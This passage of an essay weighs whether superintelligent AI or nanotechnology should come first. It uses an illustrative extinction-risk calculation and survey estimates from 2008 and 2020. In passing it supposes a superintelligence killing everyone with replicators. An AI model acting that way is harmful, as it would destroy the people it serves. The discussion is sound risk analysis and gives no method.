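AI is far ahead of nanotechnology and emulation, whether or not that is the best order. CBN has placed carbon atoms a pair at a time, while AI systems already design proteins and write most of the software at the leading AI companies. For either of the other two to come first, AI would probably have to be slowed down for decades.

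### How much the order matters

A calculation with invented probabilities shows what the argument depends on. Suppose humanity must get through the arrival of both technologies. If r₁ is the risk of extinction from the first, and r₂ is the risk from the second for a humanity that has survived the first, the total risk is

R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence carries a 10% risk if it comes first, and that nanotechnology carries a 5% risk if people face it without a superintelligence's help. Suppose also that a safe superintelligence would cut the nanotechnology risk to 0.5%.

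| Order and assumption | Risk from AI | Risk from nanotechnology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Nanotechnology first, with no effect on AI | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Nanotechnology first, and faster computers make AI more dangerous | 15% | 5% | 19.3% |
| Nanotechnology first, and people use it to gain time | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |
| Nanotechnology first, and it leads to wise emulated people | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
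| Both together, and AI helps attackers before shields exist | 10% | 10% | 19% |

With these numbers, developing nanotechnology first is safer only if it cuts the AI risk from 10% to below about 5.7%, which is a large reduction to expect from better sensors and some extra time.

The answer changes if AI is much more dangerous. If the AI risk is 50%, developing superintelligence first gives a total risk of 50.3%. Developing nanotechnology first would then only need to lower the AI risk to 47.6% to make up for nanotechnology's own danger. So people who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone have good reason to accept some risk from nanotechnology if it would make AI even slightly safer. Anyone who thinks AI is fairly safe should instead want its help with nanotechnology as soon as possible.

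### Published estimates

The most-quoted figures for nanotechnology come from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
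|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The median estimate of the risk of extinction from all causes was 19%. Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as nanotechnology accidents to kill everyone, which fits Drexler's view that deliberate abuse is the harder problem. They considered an engineered pandemic as likely as nanotechnology weapons to kill a billion people, but less than half as likely to cause extinction.

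The numbers are estimates by people at a conference on catastrophes, who are probably more worried about catastrophes than most experts. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although some of those may have meant zero, and they advise readers to take the results with a grain of salt. The eighteen uneventful years since then are weak evidence against the 5% figure. Even if the risk were spread evenly over the period to 2100, the risk in those years would have been only about 1%, and most people expected the danger to come later.

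In his 2002 paper, Bostrom put nanotechnology first among sudden disasters and thought it would be a mistake to set the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

By 2020 nanotechnology ranked much lower among existential risks than it once had. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He assigned one in ten to AI and one in thirty to engineered pandemics. He gave no separate figure for nanotechnology but included it in a group of other human-caused risks. He put the whole group at one in fifty, so his estimate for nanotechnology can't be more than 2%. These are his personal judgements, and he meant them to show only the right order of magnitude.

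Ord's figures cover existential catastrophes, which can leave survivors, so they aren't directly comparable with the Oxford survey's. The drop is more striking because Ord counted a wider range of disasters and still gave nanotechnology a lower number. The likely reason is that research on nanofactories had stalled while AI and biotechnology had advanced quickly. No experiment between 2008 and 2020 had shown that nanotechnology weapons were impossible.

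Nanotechnology could also play a part in a catastrophe that Ord's low figure doesn't cover. If a superintelligence killed everyone with replicators, the deaths would count under AI. Both sets of numbers are older than CBN's experiments and today's AI systems, so they are better evidence of how opinion has changed than of how large the risk is now.
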